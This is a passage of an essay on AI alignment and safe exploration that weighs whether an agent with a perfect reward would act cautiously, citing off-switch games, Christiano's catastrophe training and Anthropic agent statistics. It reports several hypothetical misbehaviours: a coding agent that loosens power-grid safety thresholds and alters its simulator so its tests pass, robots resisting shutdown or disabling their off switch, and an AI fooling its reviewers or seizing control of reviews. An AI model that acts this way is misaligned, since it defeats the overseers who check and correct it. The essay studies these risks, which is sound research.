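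Byrnes imagines the adjustable reward as a hundred measured signals that can be weighted in any combination according to the feedback. If every combination leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. An agent could also raise its score by forcing the user to give good feedback. Byrnes acknowledges that the original description of the scheme is vague and that he may have misread it.

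Much of this reply concerns agents with bad reward functions, so it doesn't bear on the claim that a perfect one is enough. The point about timing counts against that claim, because even with a perfect reward function, an agent can only discover an error in a value estimate afterwards. A false belief can also make such an agent resist correction. The robot in the hall expects 18 points from the far door, so it would count being switched off for retraining as a loss. A more capable robot might take its owners' interference as a sign that something was wrong with the door.

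Christiano has himself explained how a good record of repairs can mislead. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, he imagined an AI system as an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee fools a weekly review, the employer notices the following week and starts judging performance over a month. Each failure that comes to light can be fixed in this way, by judging the system over a longer period. The remaining failures always take longer to appear, or are more elaborate, than any seen so far. One of them may be irreversible, for instance if AI systems take control of the reviews. Christiano's employee has the wrong goal, but the same problem arises with honest mistakes, because a long series of easy repairs shows only that the mistakes so far were easy to repair.

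### When one mistake is too many

Christiano divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes. His *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) is an earlier attempt at the second problem. A catastrophe is an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Retraining the agent afterwards would be too late, so it has to learn to avoid catastrophes before one happens.

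Christiano imagines an agent that works in episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the designers can show any transcript, real or made up, to an "oracle", such as a quality-control analyst, who decides whether it is catastrophic. The agent can't consult the oracle while acting, because there isn't time. A single real catastrophe counts as complete failure, and Christiano judges a method by the probability of such a failure and by the total reward if none occurs.

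If the designers could ask the oracle as often as they liked, the following procedure would work:

1. Before each real episode, run the agent in every possible simulated environment.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. When no environment produces a catastrophe, let the agent act for real.

A competent agent would need only a limited number of these corrections, but the search is difficult because the number of possible environments grows exponentially. If the agent can make any of ten observations at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try.

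Christiano's practical substitute is adversarial training. A second AI system acts as the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. Before each real episode, it plays a set number of games against the agent, which trains on every game the agent loses. The hope is that if the adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either. Christiano says the idea has serious problems and he doesn't think it can work on its own.

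The method would let an agent learn about danger without anyone being hurt, provided someone else already understands the danger. An adversary that never thinks of a cellar behind the door won't test how the robot handles one. The oracle must also recognise a catastrophic decision from the transcript. Christiano accepts that a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge, and he suggests using a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. If the action is novel, even this team may not know what it leads to.

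He also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objected that this can't be true if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges by results alone, because some environments produce a disaster whatever the agent does. The oracle would have to judge whether the agent could have known that its action would end badly. By that standard, a disaster the agent could not have foreseen is not a failure, even though the damage is the same.

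*Online Learning 2*, a later attempt to make these ideas rigorous, identifies conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, but calls them "very tricky to meet." One condition is that training must be separate from real use, so that failures in training are harmless. An agent that escaped from its training simulation would break this condition.

### Are present deployments low-stakes?

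Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to design a deployment that meets Christiano's condition. They outline how a developer might argue that an AI system doing research inside an AI company won't cause unacceptable harm. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

In their plan, the system works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. A second copy answers questions but can't run code. Throughout, AI systems debate whether each answer or action is right, and the developers keep retraining the system on the results. Isolation and resetting keep ρ small in the bound, and constant retraining keeps $k$ small.

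Buhl and colleagues consider it plausible that this arrangement is low-stakes, provided the data centre is secure and the system isn't extremely superhuman. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, partly because nobody knows how to rule out that a system is holding back during training. They also say that relying on retraining doesn't work in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great harm. In their work, then, developers have to put a good deal of effort into making the stakes low.

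OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes a related argument about the company's products in general. It says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, but now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If progress is gradual, it argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Like retraining, this works only if each system's mistakes are small enough to learn from.

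The best figures on actual use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses 998,481 tool calls by agents built on the company's Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% of these actions appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Most of the actions were low-risk.

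Judging by these figures, the typical action of a present agent seems low-stakes. Even irreversible actions are often minor, such as Anthropic's example of sending an email to a customer. But ρ depends on the worst decision, not the typical one. In a sample of this size, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions, and a single deletion of a company's live data would make a large difference. Anthropic warns that one error can have significant consequences. Its riskier categories include moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories and retrieving patients' medical records, although some of these actions may have been simulations.

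The study also has limits. Claude did the rating, the data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and the researchers could only look at each action separately, so they couldn't see whether a series of harmless steps added up to something serious. People were less often involved in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%). Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where versions and backups make many mistakes easy to undo, but Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields with higher stakes.

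## The view that a capable agent with the right objective would be careful unprompted

Retraining comes too late when an action can't be undone, however rare such actions are. Someone has to take precautions beforehand, and some researchers expect the agent to do so. An agent that values everything its designers value also wants to avoid ruining those things, so it has as much reason as they do to investigate, try the action on a small scale or ask someone, whenever that is worthwhile.

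Christiano compares an AI system that is trying to do what its user wants to a devoted human assistant. An assistant who isn't sure whether their employer prefers apples or oranges will consider how much the choice matters, how confident they are in their guess and how annoying a question would be, without needing a rule about asking. A perfect reward function would settle which fruit the employer prefers. But an assistant who knows the employer likes oranges may still wonder whether the oranges will keep until Friday, and can reason about that in the same way.

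Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, separates getting an AI system to try to do what people want from making it competent enough to succeed, and he thinks the first is the urgent problem. A well-motivated system would certainly make mistakes, but he considers it much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He expects it to realize easily that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understands people's values better. An agent with a perfect reward function would already know which losses matter, so it would only have to work out which actions cause them.

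On this view, designers don't have to add a penalty for risk or a list of forbidden actions, because an agent that maximizes expected reward will be cautious as long as it is uncertain about the right things.

### What a question is worth

An agent that is unsure about the dynamics can keep several world models and give each a probability. To evaluate a plan, it works out the total reward under each model and averages the results, weighted by these probabilities. After each observation, it raises the probabilities of the models that predicted it and lowers the others.

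A plan can include finding something out. "Look first, then decide" scores well if the agent would decide differently depending on what it saw. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it finds something out before it acts. For a free and reliable answer, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max_a Q_w(a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_w\big[Q_w(a)\big]$$

Here $w$ is the true world and $Q_w(a)$ is the value of action $a$ in it. In the first term the agent learns which world it is in and then picks the best action, while in the second it has to pick one action for all the possible worlds. The difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

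Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.6, and a novel action is worth 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it ruins everything. The agent can ask someone who knows which is the case. If the agent thinks the novel action is 70% likely to be harmless, taking it without asking is worth 0.7 on average. If it asks first, it has a 70% chance of getting 1 and a 30% chance of falling back on 0.6, which is worth 0.88 on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.18.

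| Belief that the novel action is harmless | Value of trying it at once | Value of the familiar action | Value of asking first | Most the question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 0.006 |

If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.01, the agent asks when it is 90% confident that the action is harmless, but not when it is 99% confident. Not asking at 99% is right if the action really is harmless 99 times out of 100. But if the agent is 99% confident and the true chance of ruin is 30%, trying the action is worth 0.70, while asking first would have been worth 0.87, even after subtracting the 0.01. The agent skips the question because of the same false belief that makes the action dangerous, so it is less cautious when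 it does not foresee the harm.

Defenders of the view can reply that the table's penalty for ruin is far too small. If the penalty is 1,000 points instead, the novel action at 99% is worth about −9, so the agent won't try it without checking, and a question is worth up to about 0.4. If the penalty for asking is 0.01 points, the agent will skip the question only when it puts the chance of ruin below about 1 in 100,000. A reward function that counts the full harm of a disaster can therefore make an agent check even remote possibilities. I think this is the best argument for the view. But it works only if the agent has thought of the disaster, because a loss with a probability of zero adds nothing to the calculation, however large it is.

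Suppose the robot in the hall can spend a minute looking through the far door, earning nothing while it does. If it puts the chance of a cellar at 5%, rolling straight on is worth 14.85 points and looking first is worth 0.9 × (0.95 × 18 + 0.05 × 10) = 15.84, so it looks. It looks first whenever it puts the chance of a cellar between about 3% and 86%. But the robot in the original story gave the cellar no chance. By its calculation, rolling on was worth 18 points and looking first was worth 16.2, so looking would have lost it 1.8 points.

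A more sensible robot would notice that it was in a new house and reserve some probability for surprises. Reserving 5% for an unpleasant surprise behind the door would be enough to make it look. Reserving probability for surprises in general is harder, because leaving the door alone might have unpleasant consequences too. To decide which possibility to check, the robot needs some idea of what the surprises might be, which depends on how much it can infer about actions it has never tried.

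### Where the agent's uncertainty comes from

Shah discussed this point with Evan Hubinger, who also works on AI safety. Hubinger argued that good exploration depends on the value of information, and that ideally an agent would explore because exploring helps it reach its goal. He worried that it would then explore only to serve the goal it had already learned. For example, if designers wanted an agent to reach the end of a maze but it wrongly learned to look for a green arrow, it might become very good at searching larger mazes. But it would have no reason to try both the arrow and the end to see which was right.

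This worry is about a wrong goal, so it is outside the dispute over perfect reward functions. Shah's more relevant answer was that an agent could also use the value of information to explore possible goals, provided it had a well-specified probability distribution over them. Without one, it has no proper way to do this, just as it has no proper way to explore what actions do without a prior over what a new action may show. He thought designers need to restrain exploration only if they worry that the agent can't do these calculations properly. Hubinger agreed that an agent with the right uncertainty would do the right thing, but pointed out that getting the right uncertainty could be quite difficult.

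They both expect a capable agent to explore sensibly if it has reasonable beliefs about what might go wrong. The open question is whether it will have such beliefs.

Shah also distinguished exploration that an agent chooses from exploration that a training algorithm imposes on it. This distinction weakens the 2017 island results as evidence against the view that a capable agent would be careful, because Rainbow explored at random and did not decide whether an experiment was worth the risk. Agents can learn to gather information for themselves. Shah's example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 and learned to check how much health a monster called Roshan had in the current game. It learned this because its designers varied such details during training. The habit is useful, but it concerns a quantity that had already varied in training.

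### An agent that fears the wrong thing

An agent that reasons perfectly can also fail because of its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed earlier. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives each a positive prior probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is an extreme case of a capable agent, and nothing is wrong with its reward.

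Leike and Hutter show that its behaviour can depend almost entirely on its prior. Choose any policy π that a computer could carry out. Now imagine an environment ν that looks perfectly ordinary while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever as soon as it does anything else. They call this outcome "hell" and the resulting prior dogmatic. If ξ is AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments and ε is a small positive number, the dogmatic mixture is

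$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

Only the relative weights matter. If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that it is in ν. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from π has an expected value below 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum reward outside ν. The agent will therefore follow π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if another policy would actually earn close to 1.

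While the agent follows π, further experience can't change the relative probabilities of ν and ξ, because both predict exactly the same observations. It could test its belief only by departing from π, which it thinks would be fatal. Asking somebody would also depart from π, unless π includes asking. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI in general learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but not of the alternatives.

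A dogmatic agent would be timid if π were timid, but π can be any computable policy. If π rolls through every unfamiliar door, there is a prior under which the agent does the same because it expects something terrible to happen if it doesn't.

Leike and Hutter say that an extra drive to explore, or a degree of optimism, would alleviate the problem of bad priors. This is dangerous in an environment with traps, because an agent that tries untested actions to get over its groundless fears will also try the ones that really are fatal. Some designers instead have the agent plan for the worst world it finds plausible, so it matters even more which worlds it finds plausible.

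Finding such a prior in a real system would be surprising, since Leike and Hutter designed theirs to cause problems. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the agent's own mixture, so the problem doesn't depend on the mixture being in the class, but the prior is just as contrived. A system trained on human writing starts with a great deal of ordinary knowledge about what is dangerous. The theorem does rule out the strongest version of the view, that intelligence and the right reward produce sensible caution whatever the agent believed at the start.

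### Leaving the decision to a person

If a person knows something the agent doesn't, the agent may do best by letting that person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this mathematically. A robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to decide whether to switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and being off is worth 0. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows $U$.

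Let $U$ be 10 with probability 70% and −10 with probability 30%. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. If the robot waits, a rational person permits the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 7. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because whenever the person would press the switch, the robot would prefer to be off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same reasoning as in the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

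The incentive to wait fades as the robot becomes more confident, just as the incentive to ask a question did. If the robot puts the chance of a good action at 99%, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth only about 9.4, so the confident robot acts without waiting. The less confident robot still waits, because waiting is worth 6.5 and acting is worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger a big red off switch.

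A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting, and is willing to wait only if the person never makes a mistake. This seems to suggest that a perfect reward function would make an agent less willing to accept correction. That is partly right, because an agent that knows exactly what people want has one less reason to defer to them.

But $U$ is the value of an action, so it depends on the facts as well as on what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say in a footnote that a robot may still need an off switch even if it knows a person's utility function exactly. If it lacks some key fact, it may choose an action that the person knows to be disastrous. The robot in the hall and its owners agree completely about what a cellar is worth, but only the owners know where the cellar is. A robot that allowed for the possibility that its owners knew something it didn't would have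 a good reason to let them stop it.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to cases where the AI system and the person know different facts. They prove that the system can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that the system knows, and that the system never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. Between these two cases the results are less clear-cut, even though the system and the person share the same reward.

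In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and they pay as follows if the code runs:

| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

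The person can see a request to run the code but can't tell which kind of code it is. If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best to refuse when the computer has version 1.0 and agree when it has version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs older code without asking and waits only when the code is newer. The assistant then sometimes runs older code on version 2.0 and loses a point, although the person could have told it which version the computer had.

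That loss is small, and both sides would accept it in advance. The example shows that an agent with the right objective may reasonably go ahead without asking somebody who knows more about an important fact, because a yes or no conveys only part of what that person knows. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less. They assume throughout that asking itself has no downside.

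In other versions of the game, deference also depends on the robot's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a person of limited rationality leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. That model assumes the robot and the person both know the prior, and leaves open how much the result depends on it.

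Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't solve that by making it as unsure as possible, because an underconfident robot is ineffective. The researchers also warn that the person is the robot's only source of information in their model, and that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable its off switch, gather information and then decide for itself. So an agent that tends to investigate won't necessarily leave the decision to people.

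### When competence is the danger

Some recent work seems to suggest that ignorance is hardly a danger. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that catastrophic risk comes from extraordinary competence rather than incompetence. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective is much more dangerous, because it may rearrange the world into something people can't live in.

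Their more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The result may be a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random changes would probably never get any of them accepted.

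In the formal model, the designers have a true reward function over outcomes, but the agent maximizes a fixed approximation of it, the proxy. Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best that a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward can achieve on average. The lower one is what a fully informed agent achieves by maximizing an objective unrelated to the true one. The main theorem relies on these conditions:

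- The agent knows the true environment and finds the policy that is best according to the proxy.
- The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, so the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward function implies.
- Which results the agent can bring about has no connection with which results are good.
- The worth of one outcome says nothing about the worth of another. (A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not between them.)

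Under these conditions, a proxy that keeps the agent above the threshold must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The safety threshold is $V^\dagger$, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward at the lower baseline. The divergence $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. The number $p$ is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. If $p$ is small, the designers must describe many good outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unreachable.

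The formula alone doesn't make the task impossible. With a threshold of 0.5, a lower figure of 0.01 and $p$ at one in a million, it gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive amount by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designers might need millions or billions of them. The result also depends heavily on the fourth condition, since in reality someone who learns that one blackout is bad learns something about other blackouts. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave most kinds of generalization to future work.

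None of this conflicts with the argument from ignorance, which concerns a different danger. The agent in the model has the wrong objective but knows what every policy leads to, so it would do as well as possible if we gave it a perfect reward function. The robot in the hall already has the right objective but is wrong about its environment, and the model leaves out that kind of mistake.

The result also depends partly on an assumption that random behaviour is relatively safe. The theorem covers only cases where an uninformed policy does better than one that competently pursues an unrelated objective. That seems plausible for the humanoid robot and the power grid, where doing serious damage takes skill, but less plausible where a trap is one step away. In the island world a random step could put the robot in the water, and in the three-room house a robot that chose at random would soon be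 in the cellar.

An agent can be skilled enough to get a change to the power grid accepted and still not know about the one old relay that will fail because of it. Someone who expects capable agents to be careful might use the result to argue that an ignorant agent is too clumsy to do much harm and a capable one knows enough to avoid it. This argument would work if agents were equally capable at everything, which the power grid example shows they need not be.

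The two dangers also call for different precautions. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting a system's capabilities, for example by keeping it close to its earlier behaviour or by stopping its training early, both of which they say can be seen as limiting what it learns about its environment. They show that under mild conditions a suitably limited agent can beat the uninformed baseline even with a crude proxy. This is reasonable advice for designers who doubt their reward function, but if the function is perfect, the same limits may keep the robot from learning where the door leads. They also suggest that the agent keep asking the designers about outcomes it is uncertain about. This doesn't have the same drawback, but the agent will ask only if it is uncertain.

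## Whether an agent can learn what is dangerous without suffering it

An agent can know that it is uncertain about what an action does and still have no safe way to find out. If nobody can tell it and it can't work out the answer, it has to try the action, and if the action leads into a trap, trying it does the damage.

The simplest case is the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the agent must choose between two untried actions that it can't tell apart. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why nobody can promise good results in an unknown environment without further assumptions.

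Suppose the left-hand action leads to Heaven and the right-hand action to Hell in one possible world, and the reverse is true in another. The reward function is the same in both worlds (1 point for each step in Heaven, 0 for each step in Hell), and the agent knows it exactly. Before its first move the agent cannot tell the worlds apart, so it goes left with the same probability $q$ in both. Over $T$ steps its expected regret, compared with the best policy, is $(1-q)T$ in one world and $qT$ in the other. These add up to $T$, so the agent loses at least $T/2$ points on average in at least one of the worlds. Tossing a coin minimises this worst-case loss, but still loses an average of 500 points over 1,000 steps and 5,000 over 10,000.

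Learning theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Here the average loss never falls below half a point per step in the worse of the two worlds.

Letting the agent decline to choose helps only partly. Suppose it can stay where it is for 0.6 points per step, and a single untried action leads either to Heaven or to Hell. Always staying loses 0.4 points per step if the action leads to Heaven, and always trying the action loses 0.6 if it leads to Hell. The best compromise is to try the action with probability 40%, which loses 0.24 points per step on average in either case. This is less than half a point, but the total loss still grows in proportion to $T$.

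### What trial and error costs

Most learning agents experiment many times rather than once, often by taking a random action on a small fixed share of steps. Rainbow, one of the algorithms that learned the island route by falling in the water, eventually took random actions on 1% of steps. If one in ten of these random actions is fatal, the agent has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of destroying itself at each step. Its chance of surviving $n$ steps is $0.999^n$, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000.

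An obvious improvement is to explore less as time goes on. The agent might explore at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, or more cautiously with probability $1/t^2$. With one exploratory action in ten still fatal, the schedules compare as follows:

| Chance of exploring at step t | Expected experiments in 1,000 steps, if it survives | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 5,000 steps | Survives 1,000,000 steps | Survives forever |
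|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 37% | 0.7% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| 1/t | 7.5 | 47% | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

If the experiments are independent, ruin is certain when the probabilities of exploring add up to infinity. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so an agent on the 1/t schedule keeps experimenting forever and eventually takes a fatal action, though its chance of survival takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps to fall to 1%. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is only about 1.64, so an agent on the 1/t² schedule runs fewer than two experiments on average. If it has ten actions to choose from, it will probably never try most of them.

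Sutton and Barto's guarantee that average rewards converge to the true action values applies only if the agent keeps trying every action without limit. An agent that meets this condition will keep trying fatal actions for as long as it survives.

The calculation assumes that the agent can't tell a fatal experiment from a harmless one. If it recognised and skipped nine out of ten fatal experiments, exploring on 1% of steps would leave it a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, but still less than a 1% chance of surviving 50,000. Partial knowledge helps the agent survive longer, which may be enough for a robot with a short working life.

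### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result about the conflict between learning and survival. It concerns agents that meet a standard called asymptotic optimality, which Hutter had proposed earlier with Tor Lattimore. An agent meets the strong version if, in every environment ν that a computer program could simulate,

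$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened to the agent before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of continuing with its own policy, and $V^*_\nu$ is the value of continuing as well as possible. Both values lie between 0 and 1. In the weak version, only the average over time of the gap between them has to go to zero.

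*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proved that no deterministic agent can satisfy the strong version. A later agent called Inq satisfies it, at least with ordinary discounting, by exploring at random whenever it expects to learn enough. Two other agents satisfy the weak version. One of them, the Thompson Sampling Agent, repeatedly picks one of the worlds it considers possible and behaves for a while as if that world were real.

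The theorem also requires the "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't reach a point after which its rewards are nearly always close to the maximum.

Under these conditions, Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event whatever, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They describe the latter as incapacitation, since an advanced agent that could no longer harm itself would have lost a great deal of its power to act. (They remark that mental hospitals know a pen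 gives a person the capacity for self-destruction.)

The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take something the agent could do whenever a certain situation recurs, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Suppose it does this only finitely many times, say four.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the fifth time, after which the agent receives the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this world, so the agent has to do well there too.
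3. Since the agent never makes the fifth attempt, it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world it passes up a value of 1 every time it walks past an outlet. By the No Heaven assumption, the value it actually gets stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.
4. The agent must therefore try everything again and again. If something it keeps having the opportunity to do causes the event with probability at least ε each time, the chance that the event hasn't happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

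For weakly optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker: the event happens, or opportunities for it stop arising with any regular frequency.

The theorem covers any event, not only damage to the agent itself. If the event is a fire that destroys the owners' house, for example, the agent either starts the fire or reaches a point where it no longer has a recognisable chance of doing so.

A perfect reward function wouldn't help, because the argument requires only that the agent be uncertain about what the mop will do. In the formal model the environment sends the agent its reward, so the agent may also be uncertain about what its designers value. But suppose it knows the reward function exactly, and some possible outcome carries the maximum reward. The imaginary second world can then produce that outcome after the fifth attempt, and the argument works as before.

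An agent that has destroyed itself can still count as optimal, because the definition compares it with the best policy from its *present* position. In the three-room house, a robot in the cellar can expect −50 points, and so could a perfect robot in the same cellar. The gap is zero, so the robot is now optimal. Plaut and colleagues make the same point about an agent in Hell, where all actions are equally bad and any choice is therefore "optimal". Low regret is a stricter standard, because it compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial than the familiar fact that agents designed for low regret fall into traps, since even an agent that meets only this much weaker standard is doomed.

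### A standard that no sensible agent should meet

The theorem applies to agents that must eventually do as well as possible in every computable world, including one in which the fifth wet mop brings endless bliss, so it doesn't show that every learner comes to harm. A sensible agent would ignore that possibility. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

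A commenter on *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the theorem, objected that an agent that must succeed in any possible universe has to allow for the laws of physics changing tomorrow. People know that these laws won't change, the commenter argued, and can do well without such exhaustive exploration. The post's writer, who had worked on the theorem with Hutter, replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

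In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked why the conclusion wasn't that designers should use Bayes-optimality instead. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected reward according to its prior, and it can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues say that this seems reasonable and give an example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to that date never coming. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the date will never come. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent never tries action 1 again.

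The writer replied to Dai that how much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. This is the same difficulty as with AIXI's dogmatic prior. A Bayes-optimal agent makes a better trade-off between learning and staying safe than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right one. It may also be hard to build. The post *computational complexity of rl with traps* points out that Bayes-optimality still makes sense as a standard when traps exist, whereas regret bounds run into trouble, but that it takes a lot of computation. Without traps, a reasonably fast algorithm can at least approach it.

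Dai's objection is a good one, and it limits the theorem's relevance to the dispute over perfect reward functions. People who expect a capable agent to be careful never claimed that it would be asymptotically optimal. But an agent that stays safe by being careful gives up any guarantee of finding the best behaviour, and its safety depends on the beliefs it started with. Cohen and colleagues similarly conclude that the familiar goals are unsuitable for safe exploration, and that researchers need to decide what they are trying to achieve. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims to do at least as well as the mentor.

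### Assumptions that make safe learning possible

Since Heaven or Hell has no solution as it stands, every positive result has to add an assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the earlier work by which one it makes:

| Assumption | Usual forms | What it would mean for the robot in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can recover from every error | The environment restarts now and then, or every situation can lead back to every other | Someone carries the robot up the cellar steps |
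| The agent has enough prior knowledge | It knows which actions are hazardous, or it knows one safe policy | The robot knows about the far door, or knows that it is safe to stay and clean the hall |
| The agent can get outside help | A mentor demonstrates what to do | The robot asks its owners about the door |

Most of learning theory assumes that agents can recover from mistakes. The usual assumption is that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so a bad experiment only wastes time. Low-stakes alignment relies on a practical version, in which people undo each mistake before it does much harm. Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption is more dangerous than most simplifications in science. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise will often do only slightly worse with another, but one designed for a recoverable environment may fail catastrophically in an environment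 with traps, because its designers chose to leave out catastrophes.

An agent can recover from its errors in a simulator because they do no real harm. This is a good way to learn about dangers that the simulator's builders knew about.

Prior knowledge is more promising for an agent that has to act in the real world, and researchers on safe exploration have studied it extensively.

### Hazards known beforehand

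The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. The designers give the agent a second set of numbers, the costs, and a budget $d$. The agent's task is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

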